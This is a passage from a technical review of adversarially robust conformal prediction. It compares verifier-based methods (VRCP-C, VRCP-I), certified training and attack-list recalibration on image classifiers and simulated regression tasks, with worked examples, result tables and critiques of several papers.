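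Bounding the two outputs separately loses much less precision here than it did with softmax. At calibration it loses none, because the worst score over the ball is the larger of two worst cases, even if they occur at different inputs, so exact output bounds give an exact score bound. At inference, exact bounds give exactly the union of the ordinary intervals over the ball, as long as none of those intervals is empty. As the input moves from the point where lo is lowest to the point where hi is highest, the interval's endpoints change continuously, so the intervals cover every value in between. Any unnecessary length therefore comes from looseness in the verifier's bounds on the network, not from combining them.

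VRCP-I also needs only two bounds per test input, where classification needs one for each label.

### A worked example

For a temperature forecast with four calibration days and α = 0.2, the rank is ⌈5 × 0.8⌉ = 4, so the threshold is the largest of the four calibration scores.

| Day | lo | hi | Actual | Score | lo_max | hi_min | Upper bound on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 16 | 13 | −3 | 11 | 15 | −2 |
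| 2 | 12 | 18 | 19 | 1 | 13 | 17.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 15 | 6 | 2 | 8.5 | 14.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 20 | 20.5 | 0.5 | 15 | 18.5 | 2 |

This gives q = 2 and q_high = 2.5. For a new input with lo = 11 and hi = 17, the ordinary interval is [9, 19] and the VRCP-C interval is [8.5, 19.5].

The length of the VRCP-I interval depends on how much the network's predictions can change near the new input. If lo can fall to 10 and hi can rise to 18.2, the interval is [8, 20.2], which is longer than VRCP-C's. If lo and hi can each move by only 0.1, the interval is [8.9, 19.1], which is shorter than VRCP-C's.

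Now suppose the network is less stable on day 4, so that hi can fall to 16.5. That day's upper bound and q_high both rise to 4. The VRCP-C interval for the new input becomes [7, 21], and all other VRCP-C intervals also grow by 3. The VRCP-I intervals stay the same.

### The three simulations

Jeary and colleagues tested both methods on small simulated worlds from the PettingZoo library, in which agents move around landmarks on a plane. In Adversary, two cooperating agents try to reach a goal landmark while avoiding an opponent. In Spread, three agents work together to stay close to three landmarks. In Push, one agent tries to keep another away from a landmark. The network takes the initial state of the world as input and predicts the 5% and 95% quantiles of the total reward over the next five steps.

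The researchers drew 5,000 starting states and simulated 25 runs from each. They used 1,000 states for training, 2,000 for calibration and 2,000 for testing, with 90% target coverage and 50 random splits. The networks had three layers, and CROWN computed the bounds for ℓ∞ perturbation budgets of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. The attacker alters only the reported state, so the true reward stays fixed, whereas moving the agents would change it.

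| Task | ε | Ordinary coverage | Ordinary length | VRCP-I coverage | VRCP-I length | VRCP-C coverage | VRCP-C length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 0.01 | 87.1% | 0.480 | 92.8% | 0.605 | 91.0% | 0.534 |
| Adversary | 0.02 | 83.4% | 0.484 | 95.1% | 0.673 | 92.3% | 0.606 |
| Adversary | 0.04 | 74.5% | 0.490 | 98.5% | 0.855 | 96.6% | 0.806 |
| Spread | 0.01 | 86.4% | 0.595 | 92.9% | 0.690 | 90.8% | 0.663 |
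| Spread | 0.02 | 83.4% | 0.602 | 95.8% | 0.769 | 93.5% | 0.762 |
| Spread | 0.04 | 76.8% | 0.612 | 99.1% | 0.992 | 97.7% | 1.054 |
| Push | 0.01 | 89.1% | 0.643 | 91.7% | 0.687 | 90.5% | 0.674 |
| Push | 0.02 | 87.5% | 0.646 | 93.4% | 0.721 | 91.0% | 0.711 |
| Push | 0.04 | 84.1% | 0.652 | 96.1% | 0.800 | 92.4% | 0.795 |

Verification lengthened the regression intervals much less than it enlarged the classification sets, where the average set became 1.9 to 3.5 times as large in the ℓ2 tests. VRCP-C intervals were 5% to 11% longer than ordinary intervals at the smallest budget and 22% to 72% longer at the largest. The increase was smallest for Push, where the attack also did the least damage, which suggests that the output of its network changes most slowly with the input.

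VRCP-I had higher coverage than VRCP-C in all nine comparisons. Its intervals were also longer, except in Spread at a budget of 0.04, where they were shorter.

### Why VRCP-C is usually shorter here

The two methods add length in different ways. VRCP-I adds

(lo(x̃) − lo_min(x̃)) + (hi_max(x̃) − hi(x̃)),

so its average extra length depends on how far the verifier lets the predictions move at a typical input. VRCP-C adds 2(q_high − q) everywhere, and that amount depends on calibration examples near the threshold. Subtracting the ordinary lengths from the robust ones gives both quantities.

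| Task | Method | Extra length, ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | VRCP-I | 0.125 | 0.189 | 0.365 |
| Adversary | VRCP-C | 0.054 | 0.122 | 0.316 |
| Spread | VRCP-I | 0.095 | 0.167 | 0.380 |
| Spread | VRCP-C | 0.068 | 0.160 | 0.442 |
| Push | VRCP-I | 0.044 | 0.075 | 0.148 |
| Push | VRCP-C | 0.031 | 0.065 | 0.143 |

Jeary and colleagues do not explain why VRCP-C does better here than in classification. One likely reason is that different kinds of examples set the threshold. In classification, the examples near the threshold are hard images, where a small perturbation tends to change the network's probabilities more than it does on clear images. VRCP-C then gives every image the large allowance that the hard ones need. In CQR, an example near the threshold is one whose reward landed outside the predicted range or close to its edge, which can happen by chance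 in the simulation even if the network is stable at that starting state.

This would remove a disadvantage for VRCP-C, but its intervals would be shorter than VRCP-I's only if the predictions were more stable at examples near the threshold than elsewhere. In Adversary at a budget of 0.01, they would have to be more than twice as stable, since VRCP-C added 0.027 at each end and VRCP-I added an average of 0.063. This could happen if most misses fall on one side and the prediction for that side changes slowly. VRCP-C would then use the stable end's allowance at both ends, while VRCP-I would need a larger allowance at the unstable end.

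The exception in Spread fits a trend across all three tasks, in which VRCP-C's extra length grows faster with the budget than VRCP-I's. Between budgets of 0.01 and 0.04, it grew by a factor of 6.5 in Spread, 5.9 in Adversary and 4.6 in Push, compared with 4.0, 2.9 and 3.4 for VRCP-I. With 2,000 calibration examples, VRCP-C's threshold is the 1,801st smallest bound, so only 199 bounds lie above it. As the budget grows, the bounds loosen most at unstable starting states. Some of these bounds pass the old threshold even though the states' ordinary scores were well below it, as happened with day 4 in the worked example. This raises the threshold, which lengthens VRCP-C's intervals for every input, whereas VRCP-I lengthens them only where the network is unstable. In Spread, VRCP-C's intervals had become longer than VRCP-I's by a budget of 0.04.

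The VRCP-I figures are also odd in a way that makes VRCP-C's advantage less certain. A ReLU network is linear over a small enough ball, so doubling the budget should double how far its predictions can move, and bounds that loosen as the budget grows should increase this further. Between budgets of 0.01 and 0.02, VRCP-C's extra length more than doubled in every task, but VRCP-I's grew by only 51% in Adversary, 76% in Spread and 70% in Push. Extending a straight line through VRCP-I's two points gives extra lengths of 0.061, 0.023 and 0.013 at a budget of zero, where VRCP-I and ordinary CQR should give the same interval.

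Without those constants, VRCP-I's extra length at 0.01 would be 0.064, 0.072 and 0.031, close to VRCP-C's 0.054, 0.068 and 0.031. At 0.04, VRCP-I would be shorter in all three tasks. These figures are extrapolated from two rounded averages, and the constant for Push is small enough to be noise, but the one for Adversary is ten times the half-width of the reported confidence intervals. A network that flattens out very close to most inputs could produce the same pattern, though VRCP-C would probably show it too. A difference in the code could also explain it. Until someone reruns the experiment with smaller budgets, its results are weak evidence that calibration-time verification gives shorter intervals in regression.

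### What a one-step attack on small networks can show

The test inputs came from the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient of a loss once and moves every coordinate by ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were linear over the ball, this step would reach the point with the highest loss. The loss may be nearly linear for a three-layer network and a small ε, so using a single step is less of a weakness here than it would be on a deep image classifier.

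The choice of loss matters more, and Jeary and colleagues do not specify it. If the attack maximised the training loss, it was poorly suited to breaking coverage. When the true reward lies between lo and hi, the training loss rises as either prediction moves away from the reward, which makes the interval longer. The attack would push the reward out of the interval only when the reward already lay outside the predicted range but within q of it. The lengths of the ordinary intervals are consistent with this. The threshold q does not depend on the attack, yet the average length grew slightly with the attack budget in every task, for example from 0.480 to 0.490 in Adversary.

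A better attack would make two attempts on each example, one to raise lo and one to lower hi, and keep whichever excluded the reward. Coverage for ordinary conformal prediction could then fall well below 74.5%. Coverage for VRCP-I and VRCP-C might also fall, but it is proven to be at least 90% on average.

The experiment shows that ordinary intervals can fail under even a simple attack, and that verified intervals can stay reasonably short on small networks with a few inputs. Such networks are close to the best case for CROWN. Predicting a number from an image, such as a person's age from a photograph, would require a much larger network, for which CROWN's bounds would be looser. The tests include no other robust method, so they cannot show whether a verifier gives shorter intervals than the alternatives. With so few inputs, a defender could probably run branch and bound, which would reveal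 how much of the extra length comes from CROWN's looseness.

### Robust regression since 2024

Newer work bounds the ends of the interval in other ways, but mostly without regression experiments. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) allows every example to move by up to ε and a fraction ρ of examples to change arbitrarily. If the score has Lipschitz constant L, the worst-case threshold is the (1−α+ρ) quantile of the clean scores plus Lε. With α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.03, this is the 93% quantile plus Lε. No finite threshold is enough once ρ reaches α.

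This applies directly to CQR. If neither lo nor hi can change by more than L times the distance the input moves, neither can the score, which is the larger of two such functions. With ρ = 0, each interval grows by 2Lε, wherever the defender makes the correction. In Adversary at ε = 0.04, VRCP-C lengthened the intervals by 0.316, so this method would give shorter intervals only if the network's L for ℓ∞ changes were below about 4. Aolaritei and colleagues also let the true answer move, which would cover a shift in the simulated world, but they tested only image classification. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies the same threshold to safe planning.

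Smoothing does not need a verifier. The single-noise method in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* applies unchanged to CQR. It may suit problems with few inputs, where an ℓ∞ ball fits inside an ℓ2 ball that is not much larger. With ten inputs, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.04 corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of 0.126. Noise with σ = 0.25 then raises the required coverage target from 90% to 96.3%, which is easy to meet with 2,000 calibration examples. It is still unknown how much the noise would lengthen the intervals, and the paper reports no regression experiment that measures this.

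*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) bounds how far a regression network's noise-averaged output can move under an ℓ2 attack. It does not use conformal prediction, but a defender could apply such bounds to smoothed versions of lo and hi in either robust construction. The defender would also have to allow for sampling error, as in classification.

Engineers face the same bounding problem when an input, such as the stiffness of a material, is known only to lie within a range. *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification* (Faza, Wauters and colleagues, 2026) compares interval propagation and CROWN with networks that learn to predict the ends of the output range directly. All of these were much faster than searching for each extreme by optimisation. Only interval propagation and CROWN would be safe in VRCP, because a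 learned range can be accurate on average and still miss the true extreme, and an optimiser can stop before reaching it.

Some systems use ordinary intervals and accept that the guarantee fails under attack. *ConfGuard* (2026) monitors language-model agents that plan machine maintenance, using a conformal interval for how long a machine will last. The interval depends only on sensor readings, so an attacker can change the interval by altering the readings but not by planting misleading text. *ConfGuard* therefore does not treat the interval as a probability statement during operation. If an attacker can change the readings only within a known budget, the interval [f_min(x̃) − q, f_max(x̃) + q] would restore the guarantee, where f_min and f_max are verified lower and upper bounds on the predicted lifetime.

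An attacker can also use prediction intervals. *INTARG* (2026) attacks time-series forecasts and uses the width of CQR intervals as a measure of the model's confidence to choose which time steps to alter. Robust coverage holds only on average, so it can fall below 90% on the steps the attacker selects. VRCP-I offers more protection than VRCP-C here because its interval contains every true value that the ordinary interval for the clean input contained.

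## Running time and network size

The regression networks were small enough for a verifier to bound quickly, but image classifiers take much longer.

### Measured times on small networks

Jeary and colleagues timed their methods on a server with one NVIDIA A40 graphics card. α-CROWN took about 0.5 seconds per image on the CIFAR-10 network and 7.2 seconds on the CIFAR-100 network, while smoothing took about 0.09 seconds on both. On TinyImageNet, CROWN took about 0.2 seconds and smoothing 0.24. At those rates, one such machine would need the following times:

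| Data set | Method | 4,500 calibration images | One million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | α-CROWN | 38 minutes | 5.8 days |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing | 7 minutes | 25 hours |
| CIFAR-100 | α-CROWN | 9 hours | 83 days |
| CIFAR-100 | Smoothing | 7 minutes | 25 hours |
| TinyImageNet | CROWN | 15 minutes | 2.3 days |
| TinyImageNet | Smoothing | 18 minutes | 2.8 days |

VRCP-C runs the verifier only on the calibration images and VRCP-I only on the queries, but smoothing has to process both. On CIFAR-10, VRCP-C therefore takes less total computing time than smoothing after about 20,500 queries, which smoothing would need half an hour to answer. On CIFAR-100, VRCP-C takes less time after about 355,000 queries, or nine hours of smoothing. On TinyImageNet, it takes less time from the start.

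VRCP-I's running time is harder to justify. The method is over five times slower than smoothing on CIFAR-10 and 80 times slower on CIFAR-100, where one GPU could process only 12,000 queries a day.

The verification times are a misleading guide to how running time grows with network size. α-CROWN took 14 times as long on the CIFAR-100 network as on the CIFAR-10 network, which has one fewer convolutional layer and a tenth as many labels. The TinyImageNet network has one more layer than the CIFAR-100 network and 200 labels, yet it was the quickest to verify because Jeary and colleagues used plain CROWN on it instead of α-CROWN.

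### From small networks to ImageNet

Massena and colleagues compare how the time to compute one score grows for each method. Here N is the number of noisy copies, t_b is the time to compute CAS's bound, and t_v is the time to run the verifier.

| Method | Calibration | Test |
|---|---|---|
| RSCP | O(N) | O(N) |
| CAS | O(N) | O(N × t_b) |
| VRCP-I | O(1) | O(t_v) |
| VRCP-C | O(t_v) | O(1) |
| lip-rcp | O(1) | O(1) |

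O(1) means the running time does not depend on N, t_b or t_v, though every method must run the network at least once. Lip-rcp is the only method with O(1) in both columns, but VRCP-C is also O(1) at test time, so lip-rcp is faster than VRCP-C only during calibration. The Lipschitz constraints make training slower. On TinyImageNet, they increased one network's running time by 9.6% compared with an identical unconstrained network.

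The verifier's cost t_v is the main obstacle for large networks. According to Massena and colleagues, it grows quadratically with the number of neurons and layers, so a network with ten times as many neurons would take about a hundred times as long. They could not run VRCP on ImageNet at all. They compared lip-rcp with CAS instead, at an ℓ2 budget of 0.02 and a 90% target:

| Method | Average set size | Coverage | Images used | Time per image |
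|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAS, 1,024 noisy copies | 1,000 | 100% | 500 | 7.92 s |
| lip-rcp | 111 | 97.4% | 50,000 | 0.012 s |

CAS was so slow that it was run on only 500 images. The small sample probably does not explain why CAS's prediction sets were useless, because lip-rcp's sets still averaged 118.5 labels when it was limited to 500 images.

Lip-rcp was 660 times faster than CAS because CAS runs the network on many noisy copies of each input. CAS took about 0.008 seconds per copy, less than lip-rcp took for its single run. A smoothing method that needs only one copy, such as RCP1, would avoid most of the extra time.

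### What current verifiers can handle

Massena and colleagues conclude that robust conformal methods based on verification have severe scalability problems. Jeary and colleagues accept that the verifier limits their method, but argue that the method works with any sound verifier and so improves whenever verifiers do. The 2026 verification competition took place two years after their paper, so it can be used to test this argument.

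Ladner and colleagues report results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 questions about 467 networks, such as whether any change within a given budget can alter the predicted label of an image. A tool had to find a proof or a counterexample before a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 questions, or 94%. Its results on five sets of image classifiers were more mixed:

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per question | Proved | Counterexample found | Unanswered |
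|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two CIFAR-100 ResNets | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet ResNet | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Two vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | about 70,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Six networks trained for verification | not listed | 6 min on average | 27 | 11 | 22 |

The CIFAR-100 networks have 17 and 19 convolutional layers, while the network Jeary and colleagues used has three. The proportion of unanswered questions is also higher than it would be for ordinary test images, because the organisers of this set left out images that plain CROWN could handle. The questions for the six networks in the last row were deliberately difficult too.

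A verifier can prove some properties of VGG-16, a full-size ImageNet classifier. But the evidence comes from only 18 questions, and in some of them the attacker could change just one pixel. Defending against changes to all 150,528 input values is much harder in general.

Even tiny transformers remain difficult to verify. The two in the competition had two or three layers and three attention heads. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 questions about them, but some of these proofs may be wrong. The benchmark's designers had removed images with known counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly reported a proof was unlikely to lose points, and ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the main track.

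The competition also included a simple baseline, SuperSimple, which searches for a counterexample with PGD and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, the two verification methods Jeary and colleagues used. SuperSimple proved 544 properties in the main track, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. It proved none for the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet ResNets, although the selection of images made this likely. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics card.

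Jeary and colleagues' reply is therefore well supported. Verifiers available in 2026 can prove many properties that CROWN and α-CROWN alone cannot, on much larger networks. Building a competitive verifier has also become easier. The runner-up, Vibecheck, scored within 3% of the winner, and its developers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

However, much of this progress is on networks that are unusually easy to verify. The CIFAR-100 ResNets were trained using CROWN bounds, and the transformers were trained on attacked images. The image verification problems also mostly concern ℓ∞ perturbations, whereas the main comparisons of conformal set sizes use ℓ2. The results therefore do not show that α,β-CROWN would give useful ℓ2 prediction sets for an ordinary ResNet.

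### A proof of robustness is not a tight score bound

A robustness question has a yes-or-no answer, so the verifier can stop as soon as its bound is tight enough to decide it. Conformal prediction often needs a tighter bound.

Suppose there are two labels, and the true label's logit exceeds the other's by at least 1.5 throughout the ball. A verifier that proves a difference of only 0.2 still shows that the prediction cannot change, and would earn full points in the competition. But VRCP-C uses an upper bound on the true label's score, which is 0.18 for a difference of 1.5 and 0.45 for a difference of 0.2. If many calibration examples near the threshold have bounds this loose, the prediction sets become much larger.

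VRCP-I can use yes-or-no questions because its threshold q is already known. To exclude label y, it is enough to prove for one other label k that

f_k(x′) − f_y(x′) > log(q/(1−q)) for every x′ in the ball.

Label k alone then has enough probability to keep y's score above q. This resembles a robustness question, except that the difference must exceed about 1.39 (for q = 0.8) instead of zero. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since several labels together can also keep y's probability low.

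VRCP-I has to check every candidate label, while a robustness proof concerns only the predicted one. At 100 seconds per label, a single image from CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels, could take almost three hours. Most labels should need far less time, but a few difficult ones are enough to make the method too slow for many uses.

VRCP-C can also find its threshold by asking the verifier yes-or-no questions. The defender picks a trial value t and asks, for each calibration example, whether the true label's score stays at or below t throughout the example's ball. If the verifier proves this for at least k examples, where k is the usual rank, t is a valid threshold and the defender can try a lower one. Otherwise, the defender tries a higher one. Seven rounds of halving narrow the threshold to a range of less than 0.01.

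For 4,500 calibration images, that is at most 31,500 questions. If every question took 100 seconds, one machine would need 36 days and a hundred machines about nine hours. The actual time would be shorter because many questions are easy and some answers carry over from one round to the next. This is a lot of computation, but it is possible before deployment and does not increase the time per query.

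Some tools handle larger networks by weakening the guarantee. NNV, another competition entrant, has a mode that uses conformal prediction to estimate the range of a network's outputs. The resulting bounds hold only with a chosen probability, so a defender who used them in place of a sound verifier's bounds would have to account for the chance that they are wrong.

### Training a network to have tight bounds

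The defender can train a network that is easier to verify, rather than improve the verifier. Jeary and colleagues suggest adversarial training, which means training on attacked images. However, De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that although adversarially trained networks withstand many attacks, verifiers usually cannot prove their robustness in a reasonable time.

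Certified training addresses this by including the verifier's bounds in the training loss. For each training image, it bounds the logits over the perturbation ball and computes the worst loss those bounds allow. A simple version minimises

κ × (loss on the clean image) + (1 − κ) × (worst loss allowed by the bounds),

where κ is between 0 and 1. Lowering κ puts more weight on verifiable robustness and less on ordinary accuracy. Newer methods replace the clean loss with the loss on an attacked image, or compute the bounds on only part of the ball.

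The best-performing methods use interval propagation, even though its bounds are the loosest. De Palma attributes their performance to interval propagation's relatively smooth and continuous loss, which is easier to train on. After training, a stronger verifier can provide the final bounds.

Certified training would tighten the bounds, which would shrink the sets of both VRCP-C and VRCP-I, but it would also make the network less accurate, which enlarges the sets even before any correction for attacks. It therefore helps only if the first effect is larger.

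The competition report gives accuracies for networks produced this way. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved, within 1,000 seconds, that no ℓ∞ attack within the budget can change the prediction.

| Data set and budget | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
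| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

At the two smaller budgets, these networks are more accurate than the ones Jeary and colleagues used, which reached 76.5% on CIFAR-10 and 29.7% on TinyImageNet. The CIFAR-10 budget of 2/255 is almost eight times their ℓ∞ budget of 0.001. Certified training could therefore improve on their prediction sets without losing accuracy. At 8/255 the loss of accuracy is much larger, and a network with only 57% accuracy needs large sets even without an attacker.

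Even with certified training and exact bounds, some prediction sets would need more than one label for coverage to reach 90%. If the standard-width CIFAR-10 network returned only its top prediction at a budget of 2/255, its coverage under the worst attack would be between 66.0% and 72.6%, depending on the results for the images that timed out.

The wide network is more accurate on clean images, but its certified accuracy is almost six points lower. This does not mean it is less robust, because the verifier ran out of time on more than twice as many images with this network. If those images are all robust, the wide network is the more robust of the two.

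### Recent work on the trade-off

In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) argue that researchers have compared certified training methods unfairly. Papers usually report one setting per method, even though a different setting can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. They ran 300 trials for each method and benchmark, then compared the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy.

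On TinyImageNet, better settings for one recent method improved both accuracies by about two percentage points over earlier results. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, there had been little progress, and basic interval-propagation training was still among the best choices when clean accuracy mattered most. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Kaulen and colleagues followed the common practice of choosing settings on the test images. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments using separate validation images to choose settings, the results were worse.

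They also found that long verification times added little to the comparison. For one method on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, reducing the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image cut the total from 1,311 hours to 208 and left the best combinations unchanged. They recommend developing networks that are quick to verify. This would suit VRCP-C, which needs bounds for thousands of calibration images.

De Palma tries to recover some of the lost accuracy with a second, adversarially trained network, called the teacher. The certified network learns to produce values similar to the teacher's in its last hidden layer, even on perturbed images, while its loss keeps its bounds tight. De Palma reports that this significantly improves the trade-off on standard image benchmarks, although a gap to adversarially trained networks remains.

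Neither Jeary and colleagues nor Massena and colleagues combined this kind of certified training with VRCP. The closest test, the comparison with lip-rcp, changed both the network and the bounding method. A direct test would run VRCP on two networks of the same design, one with ordinary training and one with certified training, and compare the prediction sets at several budgets.

### Differences between training runs

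Such a test would need several training runs of each network. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small ResNets on handwritten digits, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation in accuracy was only 0.057 percentage points. They then used α,β-CROWN to check 100 images per network at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.007, and it proved robustness for 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between networks.

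The effect was smaller when the networks classified photographs of Mars by whether they showed frost, with a standard deviation of at most 11.8 points. Le and Cao used ordinary training, so certified training might give more consistent results.

Conformal set sizes may also vary less than these percentages, because score bounds change more gradually with the budget than a yes-or-no measure such as whether an image has a proof. The average share of digit images with a proof fell from 81.6% at a budget of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points for each 0.001. At roughly that rate, a difference of 28.9 points between two networks means that one withstands a budget about 0.001 larger than the other.

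Jeary and colleagues trained only one network per data set. Their narrow confidence intervals, such as 4.451 ± 0.011 labels for VRCP-I on CIFAR-10, come from splitting the same images in 50 different ways, so they don't measure how much retraining the network would change the result.

A defender can use this variation by training several networks and keeping the one with the smallest verified sets. Le and Cao warn that a network that does well on one group of images may not do well on another. Results on two halves of the test images agreed closely for the digits but much less closely for the Mars photographs. A poor choice would make the conformal sets larger but not invalidate them, provided the defender chooses the network on separate data before using the calibration set.

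## Which guarantee is worth paying for

Most of the robust methods described so far protect against every perturbation in a ball. In Jeary and colleagues' ℓ2 experiment on CIFAR-10, this protection increased the average prediction set from 1.72 labels to 4.45. Several researchers have proposed weaker guarantees that enlarge the sets less. These guarantees differ in what they assume about the attacker.

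### The dispute over the worst case

A guarantee for the whole ball doesn't depend on how the attacker works, so it still holds when new attacks are invented. Defences built against particular attacks have a poor record. *Position* (Cullen, Montague et al., 2025) describes a cycle in which training on one-step attacks led to multi-step attacks, researchers responded with defensive distillation, and attackers then defeated that too.

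Carlevaro, Oneto and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient and Robust Conformal Prediction under a Realistic Threat Model*, argue that verification guards unnecessarily against attacks that are practically impossible. Finding the most damaging point in a perturbation ball is NP-hard, so real attackers use shortcuts such as PGD, which reach only some of the points, while a verifier has to allow for all of them. They also call guarantees for the whole ball unfalsifiable, because no one can carry out some of the attacks they cover.

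The second complaint seems wrong, because a single attack that pushed coverage clearly below 90% would refute the guarantee. But no experiment can easily show that the extra labels were unnecessary, since someone might always find a stronger attack.

The first complaint is stronger, but NP-hardness concerns the worst case over all networks. A complete verifier may still find the worst input for a particular small network, and an attacker can run one too. Much of the growth in set size from 1.72 to 4.45 labels also probably comes from loose bounds rather than the worst-case guarantee itself.

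### Recalibrating on a list of known attacks

Carlevaro and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network completely but uses only attacks from a known list. Each choice of settings, such as the number of PGD steps, counts as a separate attack. Their method, PERCP, works like VRCP-C with attacks in place of the verifier:

1. Run every attack on the list against each calibration example.
2. Keep the version that gives the true label the lowest probability, and compute its score.
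3. Set the threshold from these scores, and use ordinary scores at test time.

The proof is also close to VRCP-C's. The worst score over the list is a fixed function of the example, so the worst scores of the calibration and test examples are exchangeable. No attack on the list can raise the test score above its own worst score, so coverage is at least 1−α whichever one the attacker picks. (The paper's threshold omits the usual n+1 correction, which costs about 0.02 percentage points with 4,500 calibration examples.)

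This works for the score 1 − (predicted probability). Carlevaro and colleagues also claim it for adaptive scores, reasoning incorrectly that lowering the true label's probability can never lower its score. Suppose three labels have probabilities of 0.45, 0.44 and 0.11, and the second is the true one, with an adaptive score of 0.89. If an attack changes the probabilities to 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, the true label's score falls to 0.85. The version with the lowest probability for the true label may therefore not have the highest score. Keeping the version with the highest score would repair the proof.

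They repeated Jeary and colleagues' ℓ2 experiment with a list containing only PGD, the attack used in the test.

| Data set | Ordinary size | PERCP size | VRCP-I size | PERCP coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.75 | 1.67 | 4.51 | 90% |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.82 | 4.17 | 25.13 | 90% |
| TinyImageNet | 35.91 | 12.28 | 69.57 | 91% |

These figures can't come from a like-for-like comparison. Attacking the calibration data can only raise the threshold, so with the same network, score and images, every PERCP set would contain the ordinary set. Yet the PERCP sets are smaller on average, and on TinyImageNet they are about a third of the size. In a fair comparison, they would probably be slightly larger than the ordinary sets but still far smaller than the VRCP-I sets.

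The claim that the method can be applied to large networks is easier to believe. It only requires attacking the network, so Carlevaro and colleagues could apply it to large models from RobustBench, a public collection of networks ranked by their resistance to attack. They also used much larger budgets than those in the VRCP experiments. The next table gives average set sizes for ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. BIM repeats the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in small steps, and DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted label.

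| Attack | CIFAR-10, robust network | ImageNet, robust network | ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 2.20 | 3.23 | 39.0 |
| FGSM | 2.53 | 8.12 | 499 |
| BIM | 6.94 | 7.54 | 541 |
| PGD | 6.30 | 8.35 | 1,000 |
| Most damaging of the four | 7.08 | 8.40 | 1,000 |

The prediction sets for the robust ImageNet network contain about eight of the 1,000 labels, which is small enough to be useful. No verifier in the conformal experiments could have handled a network of that size.

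### An attack that is not on the list

The same table shows how much the guarantee depends on which attacks are on the list. A defender who calibrated the ordinary ResNet-50 only for DeepFool would return about 39 labels per image. Keeping 90% coverage under PGD takes all 1,000 labels, so coverage under PGD would fall below 90% with the DeepFool threshold. How far it would fall is unknown, because the reported coverage, close to 90% in nearly every row, is only for attacks included in the calibration.

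DeepFool is a weak test of coverage because it can stop once another label scores higher than the true one, which may leave the true label in the prediction set. A list of attacks drawn from the literature on fooling classifiers may therefore omit the ones that matter most.

Carlevaro and colleagues suggest adding each newly discovered attack to the list and recomputing the threshold, which requires no retraining. But the guarantee doesn't hold from the attack's first use until the update, and the defender may not notice the failure, because the true labels of incoming images are usually unknown. They acknowledge that their method doesn't defend against attacks the defender doesn't yet know about. An attacker who knows the list has a strong incentive to look for an attack that isn't on it.

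### Guessing the attack's strength

Even a defender who knows the type of attack may not know its strength. In November 2025, Qian and Xing studied coverage when the calibration data are attacked with strength ε_cal and the test data with a different strength, ε_test. For a fixed test attack, coverage rises with ε_cal, because stronger calibration attacks raise the threshold. When the two strengths match, the scores are exchangeable again and coverage returns to its target.

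They then replace the exact target with a tolerance β. With a 90% target and β = 0.03, any coverage from 87% to 93% is acceptable. Their second theorem gives the range of test strengths for which coverage stays in this band. The length of the range is approximately

β / (G·g),

where G is how fast the true label's probability changes as the input moves, and g is the density of true-label probabilities at the threshold. If G is 2 and g is 0.5, the range is 0.03 long. A stronger calibration attack moves the range towards stronger test attacks without making it longer. A wider range takes a larger tolerance or a network whose outputs change more slowly.

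The theorem is an approximation for small perturbations, and its derivation is flawed. The derivation starts from a bound on the absolute difference between coverage and target, but this bound becomes negative when the calibration attack is much stronger than the test attack, and an absolute value can't be negative. The result makes sense only as a bound on how far coverage falls below the target.

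The practical weakness is the same as with a list. Qian and Xing use FGSM for both calibration and testing. A multi-step attack with the same ε can do more damage, so a defender who calibrates with FGSM might choose the right ε and still fall short of the target coverage.

### Protection against most random perturbations

Subhankar Ghosh and colleagues proposed a different relaxation in *Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction* (2023). They fix a probability distribution over perturbations and require the set to contain the true answer for most perturbations drawn from it. Massena and colleagues call the method a "quantile of quantiles". In outline, the defender draws many perturbations of each calibration input and takes a high quantile of the resulting scores, such as the 95th percentile. The threshold is a quantile of these values over the calibration set. The few most damaging perturbations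 of each input no longer affect the threshold, so the sets can be smaller.

A probabilistic guarantee suits non-adversarial disturbances, such as sensor noise, if the assumed distribution is realistic. But an attacker doesn't sample from that distribution and can choose a perturbation the guarantee doesn't cover.

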